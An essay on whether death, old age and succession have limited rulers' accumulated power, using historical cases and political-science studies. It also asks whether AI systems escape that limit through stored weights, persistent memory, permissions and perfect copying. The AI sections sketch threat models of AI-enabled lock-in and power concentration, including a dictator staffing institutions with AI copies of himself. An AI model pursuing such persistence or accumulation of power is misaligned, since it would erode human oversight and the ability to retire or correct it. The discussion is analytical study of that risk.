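# Mortality and Finite Careers as a Limit on Accumulated Power, in Humans and in AI Systems

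## What it means for mortality to limit power

Mortality limits power because a ruler, official or tycoon can accumulate it only while he is alive and fit to hold his position. His accumulated power consists of the offices, wealth, knowledge, loyal followers and dependence of others that he can use to get his way. When he dies or steps down, some of it passes to a successor by inheritance, appointment, election or struggle, and some disappears.

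Scholars disagree about how much mortality restrained past rulers, since rivals and institutions also restrained most of them. They also disagree about how this limit applies to artificial intelligence. AI systems do not grow old, and people can store them, copy them and restart them years later, so the limit that death places on human power might not apply to them.

### The claim in steps

Put as an argument, the claim about humans runs like this:

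1. Power takes time to build.
2. A human career is short.
3. Successors fail to keep much of what their predecessors built.
4. So no one person's power grows without end.

Building power is slow. A dictator who seizes the palace in a night still needs time to learn which generals will obey an ugly order and which ministers are lying to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik describes two conflicts that every dictatorship has to settle, one with the masses it rules and one with the elites who share power. Some dictators win the struggle with those elites, gain personal control and stay for decades.

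The losses at succession matter even more to the argument than the short careers do. If every successor received everything intact, a dynasty would pile up power just as one immortal king would. But leaders often can't hand over what makes them strong. The British magazine Prospect argues that Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping each dominate their country's politics so much that even naming an heir could not guarantee an orderly succession. That is a journalist's judgement about events that haven't happened, but the mechanism is clear enough, since followers who were loyal to one leader, or afraid of him, have no obligation to his successor.

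In the closing speech of *The Great Dictator* (1940), Charlie Chaplin offers the hope that liberty will survive because dictators die. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dictators die… and so long as men die liberty will never perish…*, takes its title from the speech and discusses what happens to that hope once medicine can hold off death. It describes hypothetical "Forever Leaders" who never face a succession and keep consolidating power until nobody inside the system can challenge them.

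The AI version of the claim doesn't depend on a medical breakthrough. A system that neither ages nor dies need not have a short career, and if its owners can copy it exactly, they need not lose anything when one copy replaces another. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. He imagines a Stalin without that brake, who in the 1950s trains an AI to imitate him closely and fills the Politburo (the party's ruling committee), the police and the army with copies. The copies would leave Stalin with no ambitious colleagues, which is at least as frightening as the longevity.

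### Three things a death can end

When a dictator dies of natural causes, his hold on office ends. His regime may survive him, and it may or may not keep pursuing his goals.

Political scientists have had to distinguish rulers from regimes in order to count either. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), define a regime by its basic rules, written or unwritten, about which group the leaders come from and whose interests matter. By that definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy, and his son succeeded him. The 1979 revolution drove out the son and put clerics in charge under different rules. That regime also outlasted its first leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, whom Ali Khamenei succeeded.

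In one dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes led to a change of regime. By that count, a researcher who treats every fallen leader as a fallen regime will underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half. The 45% covers every way of losing office, including coups and uprisings, so it doesn't measure the effect of death alone. Kendall-Taylor argues in *When Dictators Die* that a leader's death, unlike most other changes of leader, does not open the way to a new regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) qualify this in *Why Dictatorships Fall*. The death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to set off a crisis, so the dictators who accumulate the most power may pass it on least securely.

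A regime's aims can change after its leader dies, even if the regime survives. Communist rule outlasted both Stalin and Mao, but their programmes mostly did not. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for almost four decades after Stalin's death, but it killed far fewer of its own citizens than it had under him. Mao's party also kept power in China, and Deng Xiaoping began to move the country towards a market economy. Both examples come from the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued on Econlib (2005) that succession decides how long totalitarian rule can last.

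Much of the disagreement about whether mortality limits power arises because people mean different things by it. Someone who counts years in office and someone who asks whether Stalinism outlived Stalin can study the same decades and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. MacAskill says the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime.

### A simple model

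Some arithmetic shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't estimate anything about real rulers.

Let a ruler's power grow at a rate g each year for T years in office. When he goes, a share f of it reaches a successor who shares his aims. If he began with power P, he finishes with P(1+g)^T, and his successor begins with

f(1+g)^T × P.

Power grows across generations only if f(1+g)^T is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that f must be greater than 1/(1+g)^T.

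If a ruler's power grows at g = 5% a year, it multiplies by about 2.65 over a 20-year career, so the fraction f that passes to his successor has to exceed about 0.38 for power to accumulate from one ruler to the next. Over a 12-year career it multiplies by only about 1.80, and f has to exceed about 0.56. If exactly half passes on each time, every successor starts about a third stronger than his predecessor did when careers last 20 years, but about 10% weaker when they last 12. In the 12-year case, the line's power dwindles away even though each ruler gains power throughout his career.

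If T has no bound, the handover never happens, so f has no effect and one holder's power keeps growing. At 5% a year, it doubles about every 14 years. If f is 1, power grows at the same rate whatever the value of T, so a chain of 12-year rulers who each pass on everything accumulates power exactly as fast as a single ruler who never dies. An agent can therefore escape the limit through perfect succession as well as through immortality.

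The definition of f is demanding. If a successor inherits everything but uses it for other purposes, f is zero. Deng took over a party and a state that Mao had built, but to the extent that he used them for ends Mao would have hated, Mao's power was not passed on under this definition.

The model also leaves out much of what people argue about. It holds g constant, so it ignores that people may band together against a ruler who is getting too strong. And it takes T as given, without accounting for what ends a career. If a ruler never ages but his enemies have an 8% chance of removing him each year, he will last 12.5 years on average. (This yearly chance of losing power is called the *hazard*.) Abolishing old age would lengthen careers a great deal only if old age ended most of them.

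### How long does an AI live?

With a human ruler there is at least no doubt about whose career to measure. With an AI system there is.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, and then train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The architecture and the weights together define the model, and the weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model again, even fifty years later.

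An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, and talking to one doesn't normally change the weights or inform the others. When a session closes, the instance's record isn't passed on unless someone has given the system persistent memory, meaning notes, files or logs stored outside the weights that later instances can read.

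In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) favour treating an instance as a "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in one conversation on whatever hardware. They explain that an instance can't be identified with the machine it runs on, because a provider may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each of those machines also handles other people's conversations. In David Chalmers's view, set out in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the thing we talk to is also tied to the conversation and its memory, and it can survive a switch from one model to another partway through.

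The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that an instance has even that much continuity. He thinks little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model keeps reusing the results of its earlier calculations. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 separate links to what came before.

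Their dispute is about minds, but power depends more on what remains after a session ends and on who or what can still use it. Suppose a firm lets an AI system run its purchasing. The instance that negotiates with a supplier on Monday morning lasts an hour. Its notes on the supplier stay in a file until somebody erases them, and Tuesday's instance reads them. The system's password for placing orders works until somebody cancels it. Next year the developer may retire the model, or withdraw it from service, and still keep the weights for decades. Only deletion, the destruction of every copy of the weights, makes the model impossible to recover. By then the firm may no longer know how to run its purchasing without an AI system.

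An AI system may "live" for an hour, for as long as a file or password lasts, or for as long as anyone stores the weights, depending on which part of it is counted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly lists conversations, unfinished tasks, memories, learned skills, changes to the outside world and permissions to act as things that persist separately. It singles out the permissions. A system that remembers a great deal but can't act on it poses a different kind of risk from one that can repeatedly modify live systems after the original instructions are out of date. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a firm's dependence on an AI-run process can also keep that process going, even when no instance runs continuously and the system has no desire to preserve itself.

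Some agents already get their continuity entirely from outside the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes one called Ada, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which in this setup has no memory of its own between sessions. Separate software gives each session a document describing Ada's identity, including eleven explicit values, and retrieves relevant records of earlier sessions. The model's weights never change. The design does not depend on any particular model, so Ada's builders could in principle switch to a different one, but they would have to test whether the result still pursued the same aims.

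In the simple model, an instance like the firm's purchasing agent has a tiny T and needs a very high f, which it may have. If a system restarts every day and gains power at the same 5% a year, each handover has to preserve about 99.99% of what the system has gathered, or its power shrinks. No human succession comes close to that. Computers routinely copy files without error, and the passwords and the firm's dependence on the agent persist overnight without being copied. But Tuesday's instance has to work out again anything that Monday's instance worked out and didn't write down.

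### The main views

Caplan and others who stress succession hold that death and old age did much to restrain rulers. Others answer that rivals and institutions did more, because they ended or confined most careers before age could. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to match humans at every task could remove the limit, since such systems would not need to die and institutions built on them could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson responded to a similar argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objected that immortality is "far from sufficient" for either stable values or a takeover. On this view, AI systems face limits of their own. Another view is that people can restore the limit by retiring AI systems or by resetting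 them, which clears what they have gathered in use but keeps the weights.

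## How death, old age and succession limited viziers, generals and dictators

Some people think mortality was the decisive check on past rulers, because rivals and institutions could restrain an ordinary ruler but only death restrained the most powerful ones. They point to Alexander the Great, Oliver Cromwell, Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong, who all held supreme power until illness killed them. Within a generation, most of what each had built was gone or serving other purposes.

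### Loyalty and skill that nobody could inherit

Alexander died in Babylon in June 323 BC at the age of 32, ruling an empire that stretched from Greece to the Indus. His heirs were a half-brother whom the officers thought unfit to rule and a child not yet born. The generals made both of them kings and appointed one of themselves, Perdiccas, as regent. Perdiccas formally controlled the treasury and the royal army, but the other commanders had followed Alexander because he won battles and made them rich, which gave them no reason to follow Perdiccas. When he invaded Egypt in about 320 BC to discipline one of them, Ptolemy, the attack failed and his own officers murdered him. By about 310 BC both kings were dead. The generals and their sons fought for another three decades and ended up with separate kingdoms.

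Eumenes, a Greek commander among Macedonians, set up the dead Alexander's throne in a tent, with a crown and sceptre on it. He held his councils of war in front of it so that proud officers could tell themselves they were obeying the king. This worked for about two years, until his own veterans handed him over to an enemy in exchange for their captured baggage.

The political scientist Jørgen Møller, in *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), adds the examples of Genghis Khan's and Charlemagne's empires, which broke up in fights between their grandsons. The first handover in each empire largely held, but an empire weakened at every succession can break up after only a few.

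The English example is simpler, because there was one heir and the country stayed united. Oliver Cromwell, who had led Parliament's army to victory in the civil wars, ruled as Lord Protector from 1653 until he died on 3 September 1658. His council proclaimed his son Richard the same day. Richard had almost no military record, and the government owed its soldiers a great deal of back pay. In April 1659 the senior officers forced him to dissolve Parliament, and in May he resigned, about eight months after taking office. A year later England had a king again. Richard, who lived to 85, had inherited his father's office but very little of his father's hold over the army.

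Rivals brought down both Richard Cromwell and Perdiccas, but they got their chance only when Oliver Cromwell and Alexander died. The army officers who removed Richard had not been able to remove Oliver, and the generals whose own commander, Perdiccas, was killed by his men had not been able to overthrow Alexander.

### Old age

A ruler starts to lose power before he dies, because his supporters anticipate his death. They stay loyal in return for offices and income, which he can't provide once he is dead. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain that an ageing ruler without an heir therefore gives his elite less and less reason to stay loyal. Doubts about his health can be enough to undermine their loyalty. Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, explains that even a loyal subordinate who is unsure how long the leader will last may launch a coup early to secure his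 share of the spoils.

In September 1657 the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan, then 65, fell seriously ill, and a rumour spread across India that he was dead. His four sons went to war over the throne. The emperor recovered, but by then Aurangzeb was winning, and he kept his father imprisoned in the fort at Agra until his death in 1666.

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence and had been president for life since 1975. By the autumn of 1987 he was 84 and increasingly erratic. On 7 November his prime minister, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had been in the job for five weeks, produced a certificate from a group of doctors declaring him unfit to govern. Ben Ali then took over, as the constitution provided, and stayed in power until 2011.

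A count of rulers who died in office will understate how much mortality limited power. Shah Jahan and Bourguiba would be classed as removed by rivals, but in both cases the rivals acted because the ruler was old or ill.

### The crown prince problem

A ruler can name an heir so that supporters know who will reward them after he is gone. But the heir then has a stronger motive than anyone else to remove him early, and attracts the followers needed to do it. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown prince problem" in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock built a theory of autocratic succession around it in 1987. A ruler who names no heir avoids this danger but risks a struggle over the succession, which may start while he is still alive.

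Henry II of England had his eldest surviving son crowned in 1170, during his own reign, to settle the succession. The younger Henry had a royal title but almost no land or income, and in 1173 he joined the king of France in a revolt against his father that took more than a year to put down. Elizabeth I saw the danger and refused to name a successor. She told the Scottish ambassador that the English always had "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". Stalin did not name a successor either. After he died in March 1953, his lieutenants fought over the succession, and by the end of the year they had executed one of the strongest contenders, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria.

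Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, models how the conflict between a ruler and his heir develops over time. The ruler's chance of dying rises every period. The heir first decides how hard to build up his own power, then whether to try to seize the throne. If he doesn't try, the ruler chooses whether to strip him of his title. At the beginning the heir is too weak to be a threat, and near the end the ruler has no reason to remove him, because a regime without an heir may collapse when the ruler dies. The dangerous years come in between, when the heir has grown strong and the ruler is still healthy. Each may then act because he fears the other will act first, so an heir may rebel before he is strong enough to expect to win.

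The heir has reason to be afraid. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in China since 221 BC who lost their titles, and 21 of them were executed, either by the ruler who had demoted them or by the next one. The count shows what an heir stood to lose, but Zhou doesn't use it to test his claim about timing. The model also helps to explain Bourguiba's fall. Ben Ali was next in line under the constitution and could have waited for the 84-year-old president to die, but Bourguiba had reportedly begun to consider dismissing him.

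Tullock's answer was primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. It settles who the heir is, and that heir is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
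|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whoever the elite elected | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kings under primogeniture also came to the throne younger, at an average age of 26, compared with 35 where brothers inherited. This explains some of the difference in the length of reigns, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference in depositions. Smith finds a similar pattern in more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Rulers averaged a little over 15 years in dynasties with father-to-son succession and about 6 years in the others. He doesn't attribute this difference to the succession rule alone, because dynasties close to the Inner Asian steppe needed a proven cavalry commander as ruler and tended to choose one by letting the candidates fight for the throne.

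These figures only partly support the claim that death was decisive. An unsettled succession was dangerous, but a good succession rule could remove much of the danger. The French Capetians, for example, passed the crown from father to son for some three hundred years, until the direct male line ran out in 1328.

Even so, primogeniture did not stop the crown from losing power when a king died, and it regularly put children on the throne. King John of England died in 1216, during a civil war, and left a nine-year-old heir, Henry III. The boy's regents had to reconfirm Magna Carta, the charter of limits on royal power that the barons had forced on John. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes later work by Kokkonen and Sundell on 28 European states over 800 years. They looked only at monarchs who died naturally, so that current political troubles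 could not have caused the succession, and found that successions still substantially raised the risk of civil war.

Most modern dictators can't simply declare the eldest son their heir, although some have come close. Hafez al-Assad spent six years building support in Syria for his son Bashar. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), Jason Brownlee compared 258 post-war autocrats who were not monarchs and found that hereditary succession depends on whether the elite has another way to choose a successor. Elites who had never chosen a ruler through a party tended to accept the son because they feared a struggle for power. If the dictator had himself risen through a party, the next ruler usually came from the party too.

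### Why a vizier's power hung on two lives

A vizier was the chief minister of a Muslim ruler, and other monarchies had similar ministers. Such a minister could run an empire for decades, but his authority came from the ruler. His power ended when he died, and it could also end when the ruler died, because the new ruler had his own favourites and often held a grudge against the old minister.

In a hypothetical case where a minister and his ruler each have a 4% chance of dying in any year, the minister would serve 25 years on average if only his own death ended his tenure. If the ruler's death also ended it, the minister's yearly risk of losing office would be about 7.8%, and his average tenure would fall below 13 years. The risk of dismissal would shorten it further.

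Heshen, the favourite of China's Qianlong emperor, lost his power and his life within about two weeks of the emperor's death. He had risen from the palace guard in the 1770s and become extremely rich. Qianlong formally abdicated in 1796 but kept control of the government, and Heshen kept his place. After Qianlong died on 7 February 1799, his son, the Jiaqing emperor, arrested Heshen within days and seized his fortune. On 22 February he forced Heshen, who was still in his forties, to hang himself.

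A skilful minister could sometimes stay in power after his ruler died. When Sultan Suleiman died during the siege of Szigetvár in Hungary in September 1566, his grand vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, hid the death from the army for weeks while Suleiman's son Selim travelled to take command. Sokollu needed the deception because the troops would obey him only while they believed a living sultan backed his orders. He kept his office under Selim and then under Selim's son, until an assassin killed him in 1579. A few ministers elsewhere founded dynasties of their own, but most served at a ruler's pleasure for as long as that ruler lived.

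### Servants who could not bequeath

Many rulers did not rely on death alone to limit a minister's power. If a minister could leave his money and clients to a son, his family might become strong enough to threaten the throne within three or four generations. So rulers looked for servants who could have no heirs, or whose heirs could inherit nothing.

The Ottoman sultans filled many of their highest offices with men whom recruiters had taken as boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted to Islam and trained for the palace or the army. They were legally the sultan's slaves. When such an official died or fell from favour, the treasury could confiscate his estate, so a man might command armies and own several palaces and still leave his children very little. Officials responded by putting property into religious endowments, which were harder for the treasury to seize, and naming their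 descendants as the paid administrators. The sultans gave up confiscation only in the reforms of the 1820s and 1830s.

Egypt's Mamluks were slave soldiers who took over the country in 1250 and ruled it until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. They recruited by buying boys abroad and training them, and they mostly shut their own sons out of the leading ranks. The title of sultan was sometimes inherited, and descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held it for about a century, often as figureheads for the officers. Smith therefore slightly overstates the case in describing the sultanate as having no hereditary element at all, which Smith links to its frequent coups.

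Eunuchs served rulers in China, Byzantium and the Ottoman Empire, partly because a man without children had no dynasty to promote. The Catholic Church reached a similar result through celibacy. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council declared the marriages of priests invalid, which helped keep bishoprics and Church land from passing to bishops' sons. Kings liked to use churchmen as administrators for much the same reason.

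None of these barriers fully prevented men from passing power to their families. Popes promoted their nephews so often that the practice gave us the word nepotism, and a papal decree curbed it only in 1692. In China, an edict of AD 135 allowed eunuchs to pass noble titles to adopted sons. The eunuch Cao Teng adopted a boy whose own son, the warlord Cao Cao, came to control the imperial court. In 220, Cao Cao's heir deposed the last Han emperor.

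In the model above, a confiscating sultan was trying to reduce *f*, the share passed on, to zero by law. This is evidence that mortality matters, since the effort would have been pointless unless a minister's death could end the threat. It is also some evidence against that view, because a sultan who could rely on death alone would not have needed the law. Bars on inheritance limited families much more than organisations. Although bishops had no lawful heirs, successors took over their offices, and the Church kept accumulating land for centuries.

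### Caplan's argument about Stalin and Mao

Bryan Caplan makes the strongest modern version of the case. He summarised the argument in 2005 and gave it in full in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century failed to last because of something inherent in them or by accident, and concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

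Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders "were unwilling to keep paying the price in lives and wealth". He rejects revolt as the explanation. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan also rejects the idea that their systems became unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

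In the Soviet Union, Stalin's system weakened over more than one succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle after Stalin's death, released most of the slave labourers and let many of Stalin's victims back into the party. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 stopped public talk of the party's past crimes, but they did not bring back the mass killing. By 1985 the leadership had grown old and it was hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years who could still do the job, and the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided the collapse that followed if it had considered only hard-liners.

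Mao tried harder than Stalin to arrange his succession, and he faced the crown prince problem. He turned against one presumed heir, Liu Shaoqi, who died in custody in 1969. That year the party named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as Mao's successor in its constitution. Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, after what the official account calls a plot to kill Mao. Hua Guofeng, Mao's last choice, took over in 1976. Within a month he had arrested Mao's widow and her radical allies, and within about two years Deng Xiaoping had pushed him aside. Mao had purged Deng twice but let him live both times. Caplan remarks that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing everyone he suspected of sharing Deng's views.

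Caplan argues that the successors were milder mainly because of contact with freer societies. Totalitarian regimes tried to keep foreign news out, but people still learned that those living elsewhere were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by shutting the country off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a sealed country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind its neighbours until they can overthrow it at little risk.

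In a later Econlib discussion, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a reader offered a different explanation: a dictator gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as he is, both during his rise and afterwards, so the people who outlive him are bound to be gentler. The reader added that a family dynasty like North Korea's can avoid this by choosing equally brutal successors, though another participant, Alcorn, doubted that a dynasty could so easily select relatives for brutality. We can't tell from North Korea which explanation is better, because it is both a dynasty and a sealed country.

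Caplan warns about anything that would solve the succession problem. Better surveillance worries him relatively little, because these regimes could already keep the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests that exposed such people would remove that threat, and so would longer life for the leader. He writes that it is reasonable to believe Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hold back life extension, and he calls it "madness" to make everybody die of old age to avert a small risk of this kind.

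He also estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Genetic screening for personality changes the estimate much less, to 3% if parents make the choices and to 10% under extensive government regulation. He gives no separate figure for life extension. He admits that these are guesses, but they show that he expects the existence of other countries to matter far more than any one technology, even though he calls succession the key to a regime's longevity.

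Caplan argues that a dictator's death gave his successors the chance to change course, but the example of freer countries made them want to. Without that example, Stalin's successor might have ruled as Stalin did. Caplan concedes that the evidence is thin, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that he treats it as a single observation.

### What happened when leaders died in office

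Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, asked whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader dies. Leaders usually leave for a reason. Voters throw out governments during recessions, and fast growth seems to discourage coups, so a change in growth after an ordinary departure may have nothing to do with who is in charge. But the timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has no connection with the economy, so these deaths work like an experiment that replaces leaders at random.

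Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries for the years 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. The other 77 died from illness or accident, and usable growth figures were available for 57 of them. Jones and Olken also checked whether earlier growth predicted the deaths and found that it did not.

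They then compared average growth in the five years after each death with the five years before it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they needed to know how large a change to expect by chance. If the yearly noise in a country's growth has variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has variance 2σ²/5. They divided the square of each observed change by that amount and averaged the results. This average should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all 57 deaths and 1.62 for the deaths of autocrats. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

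A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, or about 2.1 points in an autocracy. These are large effects for one person. But after the deaths, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, and the average change was almost exactly zero.

China was among the clearest cases. Its economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. These cases are only illustrations. A later World Bank study, *Leader Value Added*, points out that Jones and Olken's result is evidence that leaders matter in general, but reveals little about what any particular leader contributed.

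A dictator can be very powerful in a stagnant country, so the study's findings on growth are only indirect evidence of how death limits power. If an economy's growth changes when an autocrat dies, his successor is probably not just continuing his policies, so some of the autocrat's influence has ended with his death. This agrees with Caplan's account of Stalin and Mao, and it is based on far more than two deaths. The study doesn't show how long the 57 leaders would have kept power if they had lived.

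The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature, and Jones and Olken found no effect among autocrats whose countries had parties. They take this as a sign that leaders matter where institutions are weak. But by their own account, the test can detect a leader's influence only if his successor is different from him. It would therefore also find no effect if a party replaced every dead leader with a man of identical views, however much power each of them had.

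## The view that rivals and institutions limited rulers more than death did

Most dictators lose power while they are still fit to rule, removed by colleagues, crowds or foreign armies. People who think rivals and institutions limited rulers more than death did therefore consider Stalin and Mao, who ruled until they died, misleading examples. They add that a ruler's death often did little harm to his regime, because a party or a royal family had a successor ready. If they are right on both points, a cure for old age would have changed political history much less than Caplan fears.

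### Who removes dictators

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could determine how 303 of the 316 fell. Insiders, meaning people from the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces, removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

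This count includes no natural deaths, so it can't show that rivals mattered more than mortality. But Kokkonen and Sundell note, from the same data, that most exits from authoritarian office in those years were unconstitutional. Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, counting up to 2012, found 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office. The two counts come from different datasets, but together they suggest roughly one natural death for every four removals. Half of the dictators of the period left office within about three and a half years, too soon for old age to explain most of the departures.

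Dictators fall to insiders so often because they can't govern without generals, ministers and police chiefs. A dictator promises these allies a share of power in return for their support. No court can hold him to the promise, so their only protection is the threat to remove him. Svolik calls a dictator "contested" as long as his allies can carry out that threat.

Some dictators gradually escape this position. The dictator sacks a minister or takes personal control of a police force, and his allies let it pass because they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed. Each time, he gains power at their expense, until they can no longer stop him. Svolik calls such rulers "established" and argues that they should be rare but appear in every type of dictatorship. Established autocrats usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising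 overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

So the argument that rivals limited rulers more than death did is weakest for the rulers who accumulated the most power, as Caplan would expect. But Saddam and Gaddafi show that a ruler whose colleagues cannot remove him may still be overthrown by other enemies.

### Four more years

Svolik counts Bourguiba's fall as a removal by an insider, which hides the part that age played. A better method is to measure how much a ruler's risk of losing power rises with age, whoever removes him.

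*Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to data on authoritarian leaders and using it to simulate a world in which those leaders didn't age. The simulated leaders stayed in power four years longer on average, lasting about 16 years, compared with an actual average that he put at about 12 years or a little more.

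A Cox model treats a ruler's hazard, his yearly chance of losing power, as a product of two parts:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b × age)

Here t is the number of years the ruler has held power. The baseline h₀(t) describes how the risk changes over a career for all rulers, and it can take any shape. The other part raises or lowers that risk by a fixed proportion for each year of age. If each extra year raised the risk by 3% (an invented figure), a ruler would face about 1.8 times the risk of one 20 years younger who had held power for the same time.

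The model estimates b by comparing each ruler who fell with the others who were still in power after the same length of time. If those who fell tended to be older, b is positive. A ruler still in office when the data end also counts in the comparisons for every year he survived in power.

Sandberg found that a new dictator's hazard is high because he has many enemies around him, then drops as he gets rid of them. It stays fairly low for a time before rising slowly, and Sandberg attributed only part of that rise to ageing. "Relatively few dictators actually die at home in bed," he said. Most fall to the dangerous people they surround themselves with.

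His method deals with cases like Bourguiba's. If old rulers are more likely to suffer coups, the estimated effect of age includes those coups. But age and time in office both go up by one every year, so he can separate their effects only by comparing rulers who took power at different ages. A man who seizes power at 65 may have more experience than one who does it at 40, or more enemies, and the estimated effect of ageing would then include some of the effect of that difference.

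No published version of the analysis has come to light, and the interview's reading list includes no paper on it. Sandberg didn't say which databases he used. Archigos, compiled by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, is the kind he had in mind. It covers leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and records their ages and how they came to power. Until someone repeats the analysis with data others can inspect, the four-year figure is an expert's rough estimate.

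The estimate is at least plausible. If the risk of losing power, by death or removal, were the same every year, an average of 12 years in power would mean a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and an average of 16 years would mean 6.25%. The difference, about 2.1 percentage points, is the part due to ageing. It is a quarter of the total risk, which is close to what the counts of deaths and removals suggest.

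A simulation like this assumes that everyone else would behave as before if rulers stopped ageing, which seems unlikely. A crown prince who can expect to inherit at 40 has a reason to be patient, but the heir of an ageless king would never inherit unless he removed the king. But courtiers would have no reason to desert an ageless ruler in anticipation of his death. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

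The four-year figure also measures only the length of careers. It leaves out whatever a regime loses at each succession, the part of the argument Caplan relies on most.

### Would Stalin still be in power?

Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan thought that if Stalin had found a way to stop ageing, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia in 2018, and that Sandberg disagreed.

Stalin died in 1953, so under Caplan's figure he would have to stay in power for another 65 years. For an 80% chance of that, his risk of losing power would have to average about 0.34% a year. At the 6.25% a year that Sandberg's average implies, his chance of still ruling in 2018 would be less than 2%.

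But Stalin was not an average dictator, because by 1953 he had ruled for more than a quarter of a century and had killed most of the people who might have replaced him. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at rulers more like him, using data on 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Death was the most common way to leave office for "personalist" leaders (those who had concentrated power in their own hands) who had ruled for 20 years or more. It accounted for 40% of their exits, compared with 20% for protests and 13% for civil wars. Among those who were also at least 65, half died in office.

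Those older rulers stayed in power for an average of 36 years, or about 16 years past their twentieth year in power. That corresponds to a risk of losing power of roughly 6% a year. If death accounted for half of that risk, other causes accounted for about 3% a year, and an ageless ruler of this type would have about a 13% chance of lasting another 65 years.

| Assumption about an ageless Stalin | Yearly risk of losing power | Chance of ruling from 1953 to 2018 |
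|---|---|---|
| He is like the average dictator in Sandberg's simulation | 6.25% | 2% |
| He is like other old personalist rulers, without the deaths | 3.1% | 13% |
| Caplan's reported estimate is right | 0.34% | 80% |
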